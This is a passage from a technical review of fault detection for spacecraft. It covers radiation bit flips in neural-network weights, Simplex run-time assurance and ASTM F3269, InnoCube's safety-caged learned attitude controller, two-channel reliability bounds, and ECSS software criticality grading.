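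Ma and Bloom developed a network that repairs itself without storing a second copy of its weights. During training, they push each row of weights towards a simple pattern that a few numbers can describe. In use, the software compares each row with the pattern and, if one weight stands out sharply, replaces it with a value calculated from the others.

The method was tested on six tasks that involve predicting a number, such as the remaining life of a jet engine, but not on a fault detector. Simulated radiation flipped more and more bits until the prediction error had grown by 5%. The self-repairing network typically withstood 2.04 times as many flips as an unprotected one. A standard error-correcting code, which repairs one flipped bit per memory word, allowed 1.62 times as many. At a 50% increase in error, the factors were 1.96 for the self-repairing network and 1.07 for the code. With the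 repairs, the network typically needs 2.5 times as much arithmetic.

Most CubeSats in low orbit probably do not need this method. Ma and Bloom assume about one flip per million bits per day. At that rate, their most sensitive network, unprotected, would take 1.7 years to reach a 5% increase in error. Reloading the weights from an undamaged copy once a week would keep the damage about 90 times below that level. The error-correcting code also worked better than self-repair when few bits had flipped. However, these results are medians over many random patterns of damage, and an unlucky flip in an important weight could do much more harm.

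The method would not help Kuttybayeva and colleagues' forest either, because decision trees store thresholds and links to the next test rather than rows of weights. A flipped bit in a link could send the program to the wrong part of memory.

### One upset, two failed layers

At the same rate of one flip per million bits per day, a chip with 128 kilobytes of working memory would have about one flip a day. Most flips would fall outside the detector's weights, since the same memory also holds the processor's limits, counters and control data. Flips there can do more harm, because a wrong memory address can crash the whole program, while a network can often still work with a slightly wrong weight.

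In the hybrid design, such a crash would stop both the rules and the forest. A watchdog timer can restart the processor, but neither layer monitors the satellite until the restart is complete. The hybrid checks the watchdog's status as part of its telemetry and also looks for processor overload. Both checks run on the same processor, so a halt stops them and an overload may delay them.

The layers can fail together even without a crash, because both use the same scaled data. In a hypothetical example, the program scales battery temperature so that 0 °C becomes 0 and 40 °C becomes 1, and a rule raises an alarm above 1. The computer stores the upper value, 40, as 00101000, and a single bit flip turns it into 01101000, or 104. A dangerously hot battery at 60 °C now scales to 0.58, so the rule raises no alarm and the forest also receives a normal-looking value. A reliability calculation that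 treats the two layers as independent would not account for this failure.

The order of the steps creates another shared weakness, because the published program makes its decision only after the forest has run. If the forest gets stuck in a loop, the program may not act on even a critical alarm from the rules.

Several changes would reduce these risks, although Kuttybayeva and colleagues do not describe them. The critical rules could check unscaled telemetry and trigger their response before the forest starts. The program could regularly compare its limits and model with protected copies. Many Cortex-M chips also have a memory protection unit, which can stop one task from overwriting another's data. None of these changes would keep the rules running if the processor failed, so for the most dangerous faults the satellite needs protection outside the processor, such as a circuit in the battery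 pack that disconnects the load when the voltage drops too low.

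## Run-time assurance: switching from an unproven component to a trusted one

The Remote Agent team could let unproven software run a spacecraft because conventional fault protection was ready to take over. Run-time assurance generalizes this arrangement. When engineers cannot prove in advance that a complex component is safe, they prove that a simpler one can take over before the complex one does serious harm. They developed the method for controllers, which steer machines, and only part of it applies to fault detectors.

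### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. It combines a high-performance controller that has not been proved safe, a simple controller that has, and a decision module that chooses which one controls the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

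Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with an example in which engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a faster, more complex one. The fast program runs first, with a time limit. A protective layer lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and a checker then confirms that they are in order, which takes much less work than sorting them. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct however bad the fast program is.

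A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. In Sha's design, the decision module accepts a command only if the simple controller could still cope with the state it would lead to. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and complex. The 777's secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, and the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that this simpler controller can handle.

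### The region from which recovery is possible

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, call a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over and keep the system safe indefinitely. A state can be safe without being recoverable. Foo's slides on Sha's article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the example of a car that starts to brake just before it hits a wall.

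The decision module checks the system only at intervals, so it must switch to the trusted controller if the unproven one could take the system out of the recoverable region before the next check.

Suppose a space telescope must stay at least 30° from the Sun and is turning towards it about one axis, at a rate of ω degrees per second. Its wheels can change that rate by at most a = 0.01 degrees per second in each second. The telescope needs an angle of ω²/(2a) to stop, so its state is recoverable if:

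angle from the Sun ≥ 30 + ω²/(2a)

If the checks are T seconds apart, the worst case is that the unproven controller accelerates towards the Sun at full power until the next one. The telescope would then be closer to the Sun by ωT + ½aT² and also turning faster, at ω + aT. Together these give the switching rule:

switch if angle from the Sun < 30 + ω²/(2a) + 2ωT + aT²

With a check every 10 seconds, the numbers are:

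| Turning rate (°/s) | Angle needed to stop | Recoverable down to | Switch below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5° | 30.5° | 33.5° |
| 0.5 | 12.5° | 42.5° | 53.5° |
| 1.0 | 50° | 80° | 101° |

A telescope turning toward the Sun at half a degree per second is still safe at 31° from it, but can no longer stop before it reaches 18.5°. The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller at 53.5°. With a check every second it could wait until 43.5°, so more frequent checks let the unproven controller operate closer to the Sun.

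In systems with many variables, engineers can often only approximate the recoverable region. The system is unsafe if their estimate is too large, and the simple controller takes over unnecessarily if it is too small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduced these unnecessary takeovers for a wheeled robot by doing the heavy calculations in advance and having the robot assemble the region that fits its current conditions. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The method kept the real robot safe while a learned controller drove it.

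### What the aviation standard requires

The standards organisation ASTM has turned the idea into requirements for aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, replaced a first edition from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. It divides the system into five parts:

| Part | Job | Must engineers assure it? |
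|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Produces the normal output, for example with a neural network | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other assured parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses which output to use | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one output at a time | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Yes |

Assuring a part means producing enough evidence that its developers worked with the required rigour. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the draft and describe it in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the four assured parts need the same level of rigour that the complex function would have needed on its own. If a failure of the complex function could be serious enough to call for level A, the strictest in aviation, all four must meet level A. The assurance work therefore moves to parts that are simple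 enough for engineers to assure.

The complex function can be a person rather than software. One of the standard's examples is a ground collision avoidance system of the kind fitted to US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the unassured part. The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot when the path is clear.

F3269 has two boundaries that correspond to those in the telescope example. The outer boundary, the predefined bounds, is the 30° limit, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner boundary, the trigger threshold, is where the monitor switches to the recovery function. Designers must leave enough room between the two for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

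They also have to work out the system's coverage:

coverage = (conditions in which some monitor detects misbehaviour) ∩ (conditions in which some recovery function works)

The aircraft may use the arrangement only where both conditions hold. ASTM also advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate for the monitor and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. It advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

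According to ASTM, run-time assurance lets engineers update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would suit learned detectors, although each retraining makes their false-alarm record out of date.

### A neural network steering InnoCube

InnoCube, a three-unit CubeSat from the universities of Würzburg and Berlin, has flown a learned controller inside such protection. The controller, LeLaR, is a neural network trained in simulation to turn the satellite by commanding its three reaction wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that the controller brought the satellite to within 1° of the target attitude in 114 seconds during its first test, on 30 October 2025. They describe this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit.

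The team built a "Safety Cage" around the network. One part keeps every command within fixed limits. In the later experiments, these were 1,500 rpm for two of the wheels and 700 rpm for the third, with a maximum change of 100 rpm per second. The other part is a monitor that runs separately from the control loop and checks telemetry against rules set by the operators. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the monitor would disable the controller at once. Faster rotation could bend the antennas and interfere with radio contact and solar power.

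Djebko and colleagues give inertia values from which one can estimate when this would happen. If the satellite and wheels start at rest, running either of the first two wheels up to its limit turns the satellite at about 12 degrees per second. The third wheel would turn it at about 24, above the monitor's limit of 20, because the satellite turns much more easily about its long axis. The monitor is therefore still needed despite the limits on commands. At full permitted torque, rotation about the long axis can increase by about 3.5 degrees per second every second. If the monitor checked once a second, as the control loop does, the satellite could reach about 23.5 degrees per second before the controller stopped. To keep the rate from ever exceeding 20, a Simplex switch would have to act at about 16.5.

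The satellite would then go into an idle state, with no commands sent to its wheels or magnetic coils, and after a set time the wheels would switch off to save power. An operator would have to reset the system. InnoCube still has the conventional controller it used before LeLaR, but the Safety Cage does not switch to it. The team could also have made the satellite slow its spin automatically with its magnetic coils, but judged this unnecessary at the rotation rates they had seen.

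InnoCube can recover by doing nothing because it has solar panels on all four long sides and collects more energy than it uses, even while tumbling. A satellite that has to point its panels at the Sun would need a working controller in reserve. The Safety Cage treats the controller as a black box, so it would work the same way around a conventional one. Djebko and colleagues note that the Safety Cage is to some extent ordinary FDIR.

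### Why a fault detector fits less well

A learned controller that fails usually moves something, and a monitor can measure the movement, but a fault detector only interprets data. Nagarajan and colleagues write that run-time assurance could also be applied to functions that interpret data, such as software that merges sensor readings. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends Simplex to perception, the stage at which an autonomous system interprets its surroundings, and has learned and safety components work together at that stage. Neither source gives a rule for deciding whether a fault alarm is correct.

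Sha's sorting program depends on a check that is much easier than sorting. Fault alarms often have no such check, because anything that could reliably confirm the fault would itself be a good fault detector. The exceptions are faults that a recovery procedure can test for directly, such as wear in a reaction wheel, which makes the wheel slow down too quickly when its motor is off.

Only some missed faults have a physical boundary. For a battery that overheats, the classical limit of 40 °C is the trigger threshold, and the temperature that damages the cells is the outer bound. If damage began at 60 °C and the battery warmed by one degree a minute, the classical layer would have 20 minutes to detect the fault and cut power to the heater. The ADAP antenna had no such protection, because its temperatures never crossed a limit. In ASTM's terms, the fault lay outside the coverage of every monitor,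 and if a learned detector had missed it too, nothing would have taken over.

For false alarms, the boundary is the number of recoveries the spacecraft has left. Under the Eu:CROPIS rules, one false alarm could use up the only switch to a backup unit. Although none of these works proposes it, the Simplex rule suggests letting a learned detector start a recovery only if the classical layer could still handle the next real fault afterwards. The detector could restart a sensor, which the spacecraft can do again, but it could not use up the last spare.

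The proofs behind Simplex also assume that the hardware works. Yang and colleagues state that Simplex is not meant to tolerate hardware failures, which are the main reason for having FDIR. If a wheel problem halved the telescope's braking power, the telescope would need 25° instead of 12.5° to stop from half a degree per second. A simple controller that took over at 53.5° would not stop it until 28.5°, inside the forbidden zone. Engineers would have to recalculate the region for each failure they want the spacecraft to survive.

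Finally, the classical layer never has to take over from the learned detector, because it runs all the time. Both layers can start recoveries, whereas ASTM's switch passes on the output of only one function at a time. The spacecraft can instead switch the learned detector's authority. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a learned controller likewise has authority over the physical system only when the run-time assurance mechanism allows it. The main computer could reduce the detector's authority from immediate recovery to reporting by disabling the Service 19 entry for its alarms, or cut the detector off completely with the PUS command that disables a monitor. The classical layer would continue unchanged, so there would be no risky handover.

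### When to withdraw a detector's authority

These sources most clearly support switching when the unproven component fails to produce output on time. Sha's timer rejects a program that does not finish in time, whatever the reason, and ASTM's input manager can check that data arrive at the expected rate. Similarly, the main computer could withdraw a learned detector's authority when it misses a few expected results in a row, as it would if it halted the way Remote Agent did.

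The sources only partly support withdrawing a network's authority when its inputs differ from its training data. Djebko and colleagues note that neural networks tend to fail when they extrapolate, and ASTM forbids use outside the coverage that designers have worked out. But ASTM's data checks protect the assured parts, and the standard does not require testing whether a network's inputs resemble its training data.

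This trigger also has a problem specific to fault detection. A detector trained on healthy telemetry raises an alarm because its input looks unfamiliar. If unfamiliar input also removed its authority, it could not act when it found a fault. The test therefore has to use information about the spacecraft's situation and exclude the signals the detector monitors. For example, Hera's wheel detector was trained on four months of data from a quiet cruise. The computer could limit it to reporting whenever the spacecraft enters an operating mode absent from that data. This would require only an ordinary mode check, which engineers could test fully before launch.

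The handling of repeated alarms that recovery does not clear has the weakest support. ASTM's advice on false alarms and rapid switching concerns the safety monitor, so applying it to a learned detector is an inference. The closest case in the standard is a recovery that keeps the aircraft safe but cannot return it to normal. The recovery function then stays in control, and control does not return to the complex function.

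If the same alarm returns after a sensor restart, the alarm may be false, the detector may have identified the wrong unit, or the sensor may have a permanent fault. The computer cannot distinguish these cases, but another restart is unlikely to help in any of them. It could therefore stop the detector from starting recoveries after, say, the second failed attempt, while still sending its alarms to the ground. Ordinary FDIR would escalate at this point, possibly to safe mode. When the only evidence is a learned detector's alarm, waiting until a classical monitor also detects a fault would be more cautious.

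InnoCube's limits on commands suggest another safeguard, which is to cap how many recoveries the detector may start in a day. Like those limits, the cap would work even if no one knew whether a particular output was correct. It would also limit the recoveries started by a detector that wrongly flags a different healthy unit each time, a failure that counting repeated alarms on one unit would miss.

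Returning authority to the unproven component is harder to automate. A Simplex decision module can return control once the system is well inside the recoverable region, because it can measure the system's state. But a detector that has stopped raising alarms may have recovered, or it may now be missing faults. InnoCube leaves the decision to an operator after every trigger. A learned fault detector could follow the same rule with little downside, since the classical layer is already running.

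These checks have to keep working when the detector fails. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. ADAP's separate processor largely meets both conditions, provided the checks run on the main computer. The CubeSat program that runs its rules and its random forest in sequence on one core meets neither condition.

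## The failure probability of two detection layers combined

The classical layer keeps running alongside the learned detector, so the spacecraft has two chances to detect each fault and two sources of false alarms. The pair's performance depends on the rule for triggering recovery from their outputs and on how often both fail together.

### Two rules for starting a recovery

Let a be the share of faults that the learned detector misses, and b the share that the classical layer misses. Let f and g be the shares of healthy hours in which each of them raises a false alarm. If the two layers err independently:

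| Rule | Missed faults | Healthy hours with a needless recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer can start a recovery | a · b | f + g − f · g |
| Both layers must agree | a + b − a · b | f · g |

As an invented example, suppose the two layers miss a = 20% and b = 30% of faults, and raise false alarms in f = 1% and g = 0.1% of healthy hours. If either layer can start a recovery, the spacecraft misses 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of faults and starts a needless recovery in about 1.1% of healthy hours, or roughly every four days. If both must agree, it misses 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 44% of faults, but starts a needless recovery in only 0.001% of healthy hours, or about once every 11 years.

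Under the second rule, a spacecraft whose second check is an ordinary limit check never acts on a fault that stays inside the limits. Designers who want this rule because their detector raises many false alarms can avoid the problem by using a direct test of the suspect unit as the second check.

### Faults that are hard for both layers

The figure of 6% is correct only if the layers miss faults independently, and usually they do not. Software engineers have had separate teams write programs for the same job, hoping the programs would fail on different occasions, but in experiments they failed together more often than hoped. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some cases are harder than others. When one program fails, the case is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Two programs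 that each fail once in 1,000 cases will generally fail together more than once in a million.

The same applies to detectors. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 faults never push a value out of limits, and that the limit checks miss all of these and catch the other 700. The learned detector misses 200 of the 1,000. The outcome depends on which 200:

| Where the learned detector's misses fall | Misses among the 300 inside limits | Misses among the 700 out of limits | Covariance | Missed if either can act | Missed if both must agree |
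|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 60 | 140 | 0 | 6% | 44% |
| Mostly inside limits | 150 | 50 | 0.09 | 15% | 35% |
| Mostly out of limits | 30 | 170 | −0.03 | 3% | 47% |

The individual miss rates are 20% and 30% in every row. The covariance supplies what they leave out. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give the formula, which for two detectors reads:

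probability that both miss = a · b + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

θ₁ is the probability that the learned detector misses a particular fault, and θ₂ is the probability that the classical layer misses it. Both vary from fault to fault, with averages a and b. The covariance is positive if the faults that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. In the second row, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.09, which raises the combined miss rate from 6% to 15%.

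Engineers hope for the third row, in which the learned detector is best at detecting the faults that the limits miss. Littlewood and Povyakalo accept that a negative covariance is possible but know of no way to claim one with high confidence for a particular system. The evidence from Astrone KI points towards the second row, because both the neural network and the simple rules had difficulty detecting noisy frozen values, many of which lie inside the limits.

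When failures are extremely rare, measuring the covariance is about as hard as measuring the combined failure rate directly. Fault detectors miss faults often enough that engineers could run both layers on the same injected faults and count how many both miss. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on self-driving cars, recommends estimating the correlation from experimental data where possible.

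False alarms cluster too. If all of them fell in the 5% of hours when the spacecraft is manoeuvring, the layers in the first example would raise them in 20% and 2% of those hours. Both layers would then raise a false alarm in the same hour about once every seven months instead of once every 11 years.

### Parts that both layers share

Both layers can also fail because they depend on the same sensor, power supply or processor. If such a shared failure hides a share c of all faults from both, then:

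missed faults = c + (1 − c) · (a · b + Cov)

With c at 2%, the miss rate rises from 15% to 16.7% in the second row and from 3% to 4.9% in the third. Shared parts therefore matter most when the layers otherwise complement each other well.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and the mechanism that monitors it. Engineers have to look for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which the failure of one part makes the other fail. The CubeSat program that runs its rules and its random forest on one core would have difficulty meeting this requirement.

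Two layers can rely on the same mistaken assumption, as well as on the same hardware. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one with the better health status was in charge. That computer calculated the correct pump commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms.

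A spacecraft that suppressed limit alarms whenever its learned detector reported normal operation would have the same weakness.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the covariance for one kind of system. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was only required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which are occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

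Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. A perfect B never fails. The whole system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
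3. B is either perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, and this is the same for all demands. It therefore has no bearing on whether A fails on this particular one.

It follows that:

probability that the system fails ≤ p_A · p_B

If p_B were B's failure rate, the third step would not work, because whether B fails depends on how hard the demand is.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the independence with two urns. One holds a ball for every possible demand, and the ball is black if A fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every program that B's developers might have written, and the ball is black if the program is not good enough. Drawing from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

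The argument needs some assumptions. "Perfect" has to mean that B never suffers a critical failure, which is more than matching its written specification, since the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures for simplicity. The bound also treats p_A and p_B as known, whereas an assessor has only estimates, and one doubt can affect both. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into one number, C, and assume that the system always fails if a common fault exists:

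probability that the system fails ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's estimates. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would shrink their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would only fall to about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

Random testing under realistic conditions can support a P_A as low as about 10⁻⁴ for channel A. The claim that channel B is perfect rests mainly on formal proof and analysis, and a single failure in B's final tests would disprove it.

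### Which layer is which

The learned detector is clearly channel A, since its developers already know that it misses faults. The classical layer looks like a good candidate for channel B. Its limit checks are simple enough that engineers could plausibly prove that each check raises an event whenever a value stays out of limits for the set number of samples.

However, that proof would not show that the layer detects every fault. When a gyroscope freezes inside its limits, or an antenna overheats as ADAP's did, the code works as its designers intended but misses the fault. The classical layer is then certain to be imperfect by Littlewood and Rushby's definition, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the learned detector's own miss rate.

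Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, call this kind of component a "partial checker", meaning one whose specification deliberately leaves gaps, usually for simplicity. Littlewood and Rushby warn that even a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it monitors.

The argument still works for the faults that limits can detect. The following version, an inference from these works, separates them from the rest:

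missed faults ≤ u · m₁ + (1 − u) · (C + m₂ · p_B)

- u is the share of faults that never push a value out of limits.
- m₁ is the learned detector's miss rate on those faults, and m₂ is its miss rate on all others.
- p_B is the probability that the classical layer is imperfect on the faults it is meant to catch.

In the second row of the table above, u is 0.3, m₁ is 0.5 and m₂ is about 0.07. With p_B at 0.01 and C at 10⁻⁵, the total failure probability is 15.05%. Faults inside the limits account for 15 percentage points and everything else for 0.05, so a better proof of the limit-checking code would barely change the total. To lower it, engineers would have to improve the learned detector on faults inside the limits or extend the classical layer to cover some of them, for example with a delta check on the antenna's temperatures.

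The formula also counts a late alarm as a success, but a limit check that reacts after the damage has occurred is, in practice, a miss. *Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood, 2010) extends the approach to real-time systems, where a correct result has to arrive on time.

### Objections and later versions

Popov and Strigini argue that, contrary to common belief, a simple checker's failures can be correlated with those of the component it checks, even though the two do different jobs. They show that the difficulties that arise with two similar programs also arise with a program and its checker, so knowing how dependable each one is isn't enough to tell how dependable the pair is. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem only where it is credible that one of the two is perfect.

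Another objection concerns C, which Littlewood and Povyakalo consider the hardest of the three numbers to estimate because people judge dependence poorly and rarely have much evidence about it. They developed bounds on the system's failure probability that need only separate beliefs about each channel. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻². The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷, the product of the two limits. The bound on the average failure probability is much weaker, about 0.05, because it allows for the worst possible values in the remaining 5%.

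Zhao and colleagues raise a problem with testing. In the worst case, even an endless run of successful tests does not increase confidence that B is perfect, because a program with an extremely small failure rate would pass them too. They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability no greater than some tiny value ε. The bound becomes:

probability that the system fails ≤ ε · (1 − p_B) + p_A · p_B

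Here p_B is the probability that B falls short of quasi-perfection. Tests can now lower it, but slowly. In one example with ε at 10⁻⁶, the upper bound on p_B starts at 78% and is still 74% after 100,000 successful demands. After ten million, it drops to 0.014%. For a fault detector, a demand is a fault, and a spacecraft will never encounter that many in flight. Engineers could simulate ten million limit crossings, but the test would leave out faults that cross no limit.

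### Needless activation

Littlewood and Rushby treat needless activation separately, because a second channel that reduces missed demands also brings its own false alarms. When either channel can act:

rate of needless activation ≤ F_A + F_B · P_B

F_A is channel A's false-alarm rate. F_B is the rate at which B would raise false alarms if it were imperfect, and P_B here is the probability that it is imperfect in this respect. F_B is therefore weighted by P_B, while F_A counts in full.

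At Sizewell, the complex channel's false alarms come with having a protection system at all, and the simple channel adds a small risk of more. On a spacecraft, the simple classical layer is already there, and the learned detector is the addition. Nobody can claim that the detector is perfect, so all of its false alarms add to those of the classical layer.

Littlewood and Rushby also analyse aircraft systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex component and only the monitor can raise an alarm. A one-in-1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect is low enough to reduce missed failures substantially. If a needless activation would have serious consequences, they suggest that the chance of the monitor being capable of one may have to be as low as one in a million. One in 1,000 may be enough if tests also show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely activate needlessly. They conclude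 that the consequences of a false alarm should determine how rare it has to be.

Their example of a harmful false alarm is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data bus had failed, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset of the bus, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to regain control. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving its code correct would not have prevented this. A limit check can likewise cause a needless recovery if its limits exclude a rare but healthy condition.

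Adding monitors does not avoid the trade-off. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several on a learned system that lands aircraft using camera images. Combining a monitor of operating conditions with one that detects unfamiliar images reduced the measure of remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, but raised the availability cost, which reflects needless rejections, from zero to 0.275. In a test with corrupted images, a third monitor that had done well earlier added almost nothing to what the unfamiliar-image monitor caught.

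### How often Astrone KI's network might interrupt a flight

Astrone KI's precision of 0.99 comes from simulated flights with a fault every half minute or so. The published figures also allow an estimate for healthy flight. Gallon and colleagues report 0.0057 false reactions on the gyroscope for every reaction that the injected faults should have triggered. (They call the figure a percentage, but it matches their precision only as a fraction.) Faults were 305 samples apart, and each sample lasted 0.1 seconds, so there were about 30.5 seconds of healthy data per fault:

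30.5 s ÷ 0.0057 ≈ 5,350 s ≈ 1.5 hours

The spacing also applied between faults in different sensors. If the faults alternated between the gyroscope and the accelerometer, there were about 68 seconds of healthy gyroscope data per gyroscope fault, which gives 3.3 hours between false restarts. Either way, the network would restart a healthy gyroscope every few hours of flight.

This is a rough estimate, and it rests on several assumptions:

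- The 305 samples run from the end of one fault to the start of the next, and faults last 70 samples on average.
- False reactions occur at a steady rate in healthy data. In the simulation, the network's 18-second window still contained part of the previous fault for more than half of each gap. If those remnants caused most of the false reactions, an undisturbed flight would have far fewer.
- The real gyroscope and the real flights resemble the simulated ones. Unfamiliar noise or manoeuvres could make false reactions more frequent.
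- The monitoring chain reads every output of the network and keeps the persistency of 27.

Suppose that a real gyroscope freezes once in 1,000 hours of flight, a hypothetical rate that is still pessimistic. In that time the network would start between 300 and 670 needless recoveries and, with a recall of 0.85, would probably catch the one real freeze. Its precision would fall from 0.99 to between 0.001 and 0.003, even though the network had not changed. Immediate recovery would be worthwhile only if missing a freeze did at least 350 to 800 times as much harm as a needless recovery. The ratio would have to be higher still if the classical layer would have caught some of the freezes in time on its own.

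The rate is easier to accept because the Astrone vehicle would fly only in short hops. If a hop took five minutes, one needless restart would occur in about 18 to 40 hops. But each restart would happen while the vehicle was flying within about 10 metres of the surface and relying on the gyroscope for its attitude.

### Where the fallback gives no cover

The learned detector adds most on faults that stay within limits, but the fallback catches the ones the detector misses only if their effects later push another value out of limits. The fallback works well on faults that cross a limit, but there the learned detector only adds an earlier alarm. The fallback cannot cancel a false alarm in either case.

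Overall recall hides this difference and can even rise while the two layers together miss more faults. The detector in the third row of the table misses 200 of 1,000 faults, 30 of them inside the limits. Suppose engineers retrain it and it then misses only 120, but 60 of those are inside the limits. Its recall rises from 80% to 88%, while the share of faults that both layers miss doubles from 3% to 6%.

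*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a fixed monitor with its own laser sensor could apply the brakes. The researchers tested five successive versions of the network, each in 2,400 scenarios. In the lightest traffic, the fifth version crashed 0.29 times per kilometre without the monitor, compared with 0.5 for the second. However, the monitor prevented only 57% of the fifth version's crashes, compared with 76% of the second's, because the remaining crashes were harder for it to prevent. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it.

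The simulated car was still a very poor driver, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. Their monitor also checked a controller's actions, whereas a spacecraft's limit checks look for faults in the same equipment as the learned detector. But Terrosi and colleagues call it "illusory" to measure the two parts separately and multiply the results, and they call for a joint test after every change to the learned part. For a spacecraft, that test would have to separately report the faults that the learned detector misses while readings stay within limits, because there may be no other layer to catch them.

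## Qualifying a learned detector under space and aviation standards

A good estimate of how often two detection layers fail together would not change how European standards treat the detector's software. Under ECSS's *Dependability* (2017), engineers grade each spacecraft function by the worst consequence of its failure, regardless of likelihood. Training slides from ECSS (2023) suggest that this is because nobody can show analytically that software meets a numerical safety target. A detector that raised one false alarm in a century would get the same grade as one that raised ten a day, if each false alarm could do the same harm.

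### Four grades of software

The function's grade sets the grade of the software that performs it. ECSS's *Software product assurance* (2025) lowers the software's grade by one step if there is a compensating provision, something else that deals with the consequences when the software fails:

| Worst consequence | Function | Software with no compensating provision | Software with one |
|---|---|---|---|
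| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | I | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | II | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | III | C | D |
| Minor or negligible | IV | D | – |

The grade determines how much testing and documentation the developers owe:

| Demand | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of how the software can fail, with a report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra measures for critical software | Yes | Yes | No |
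| Formal unit and integration tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unit and integration tests on code without added measuring instructions | Yes | No | No |
| Independent verification, where the risk justifies the cost | Yes | No | No |
| Verification of test procedures and data | Full | Full | By sample |
| Assurance plan, and a configuration file with each delivery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Grades A and B have the same requirements, but the customer and supplier also agree on test coverage goals that depend on the grade. For a small team, moving from grade D to grade C adds the most cost.

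Some of the extra measures that ECSS suggests, such as inspecting all the source code and testing every branch, are poorly suited to neural networks. A network performs nearly the same multiplications on every input, so a few tests may run every branch. Neither measure shows how the detector will react to a worn bearing, because that depends on the trained weights.

### Does the classical layer lower the detector's grade?

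The detector's grade drops if "at least one of the following compensating provisions is available": a hardware implementation, a software implementation or an operational procedure. A software provision takes the grade that the detector would otherwise have had, so the classical layer can lower the detector's grade only by taking the higher grade itself.

A provision must also meet conditions in ECSS's dependability and safety standards. It must at least deal with the failure before it causes harm. ECSS (2017), a handbook on software dependability, treats the matter case by case, and the answer depends on the detector's authority.

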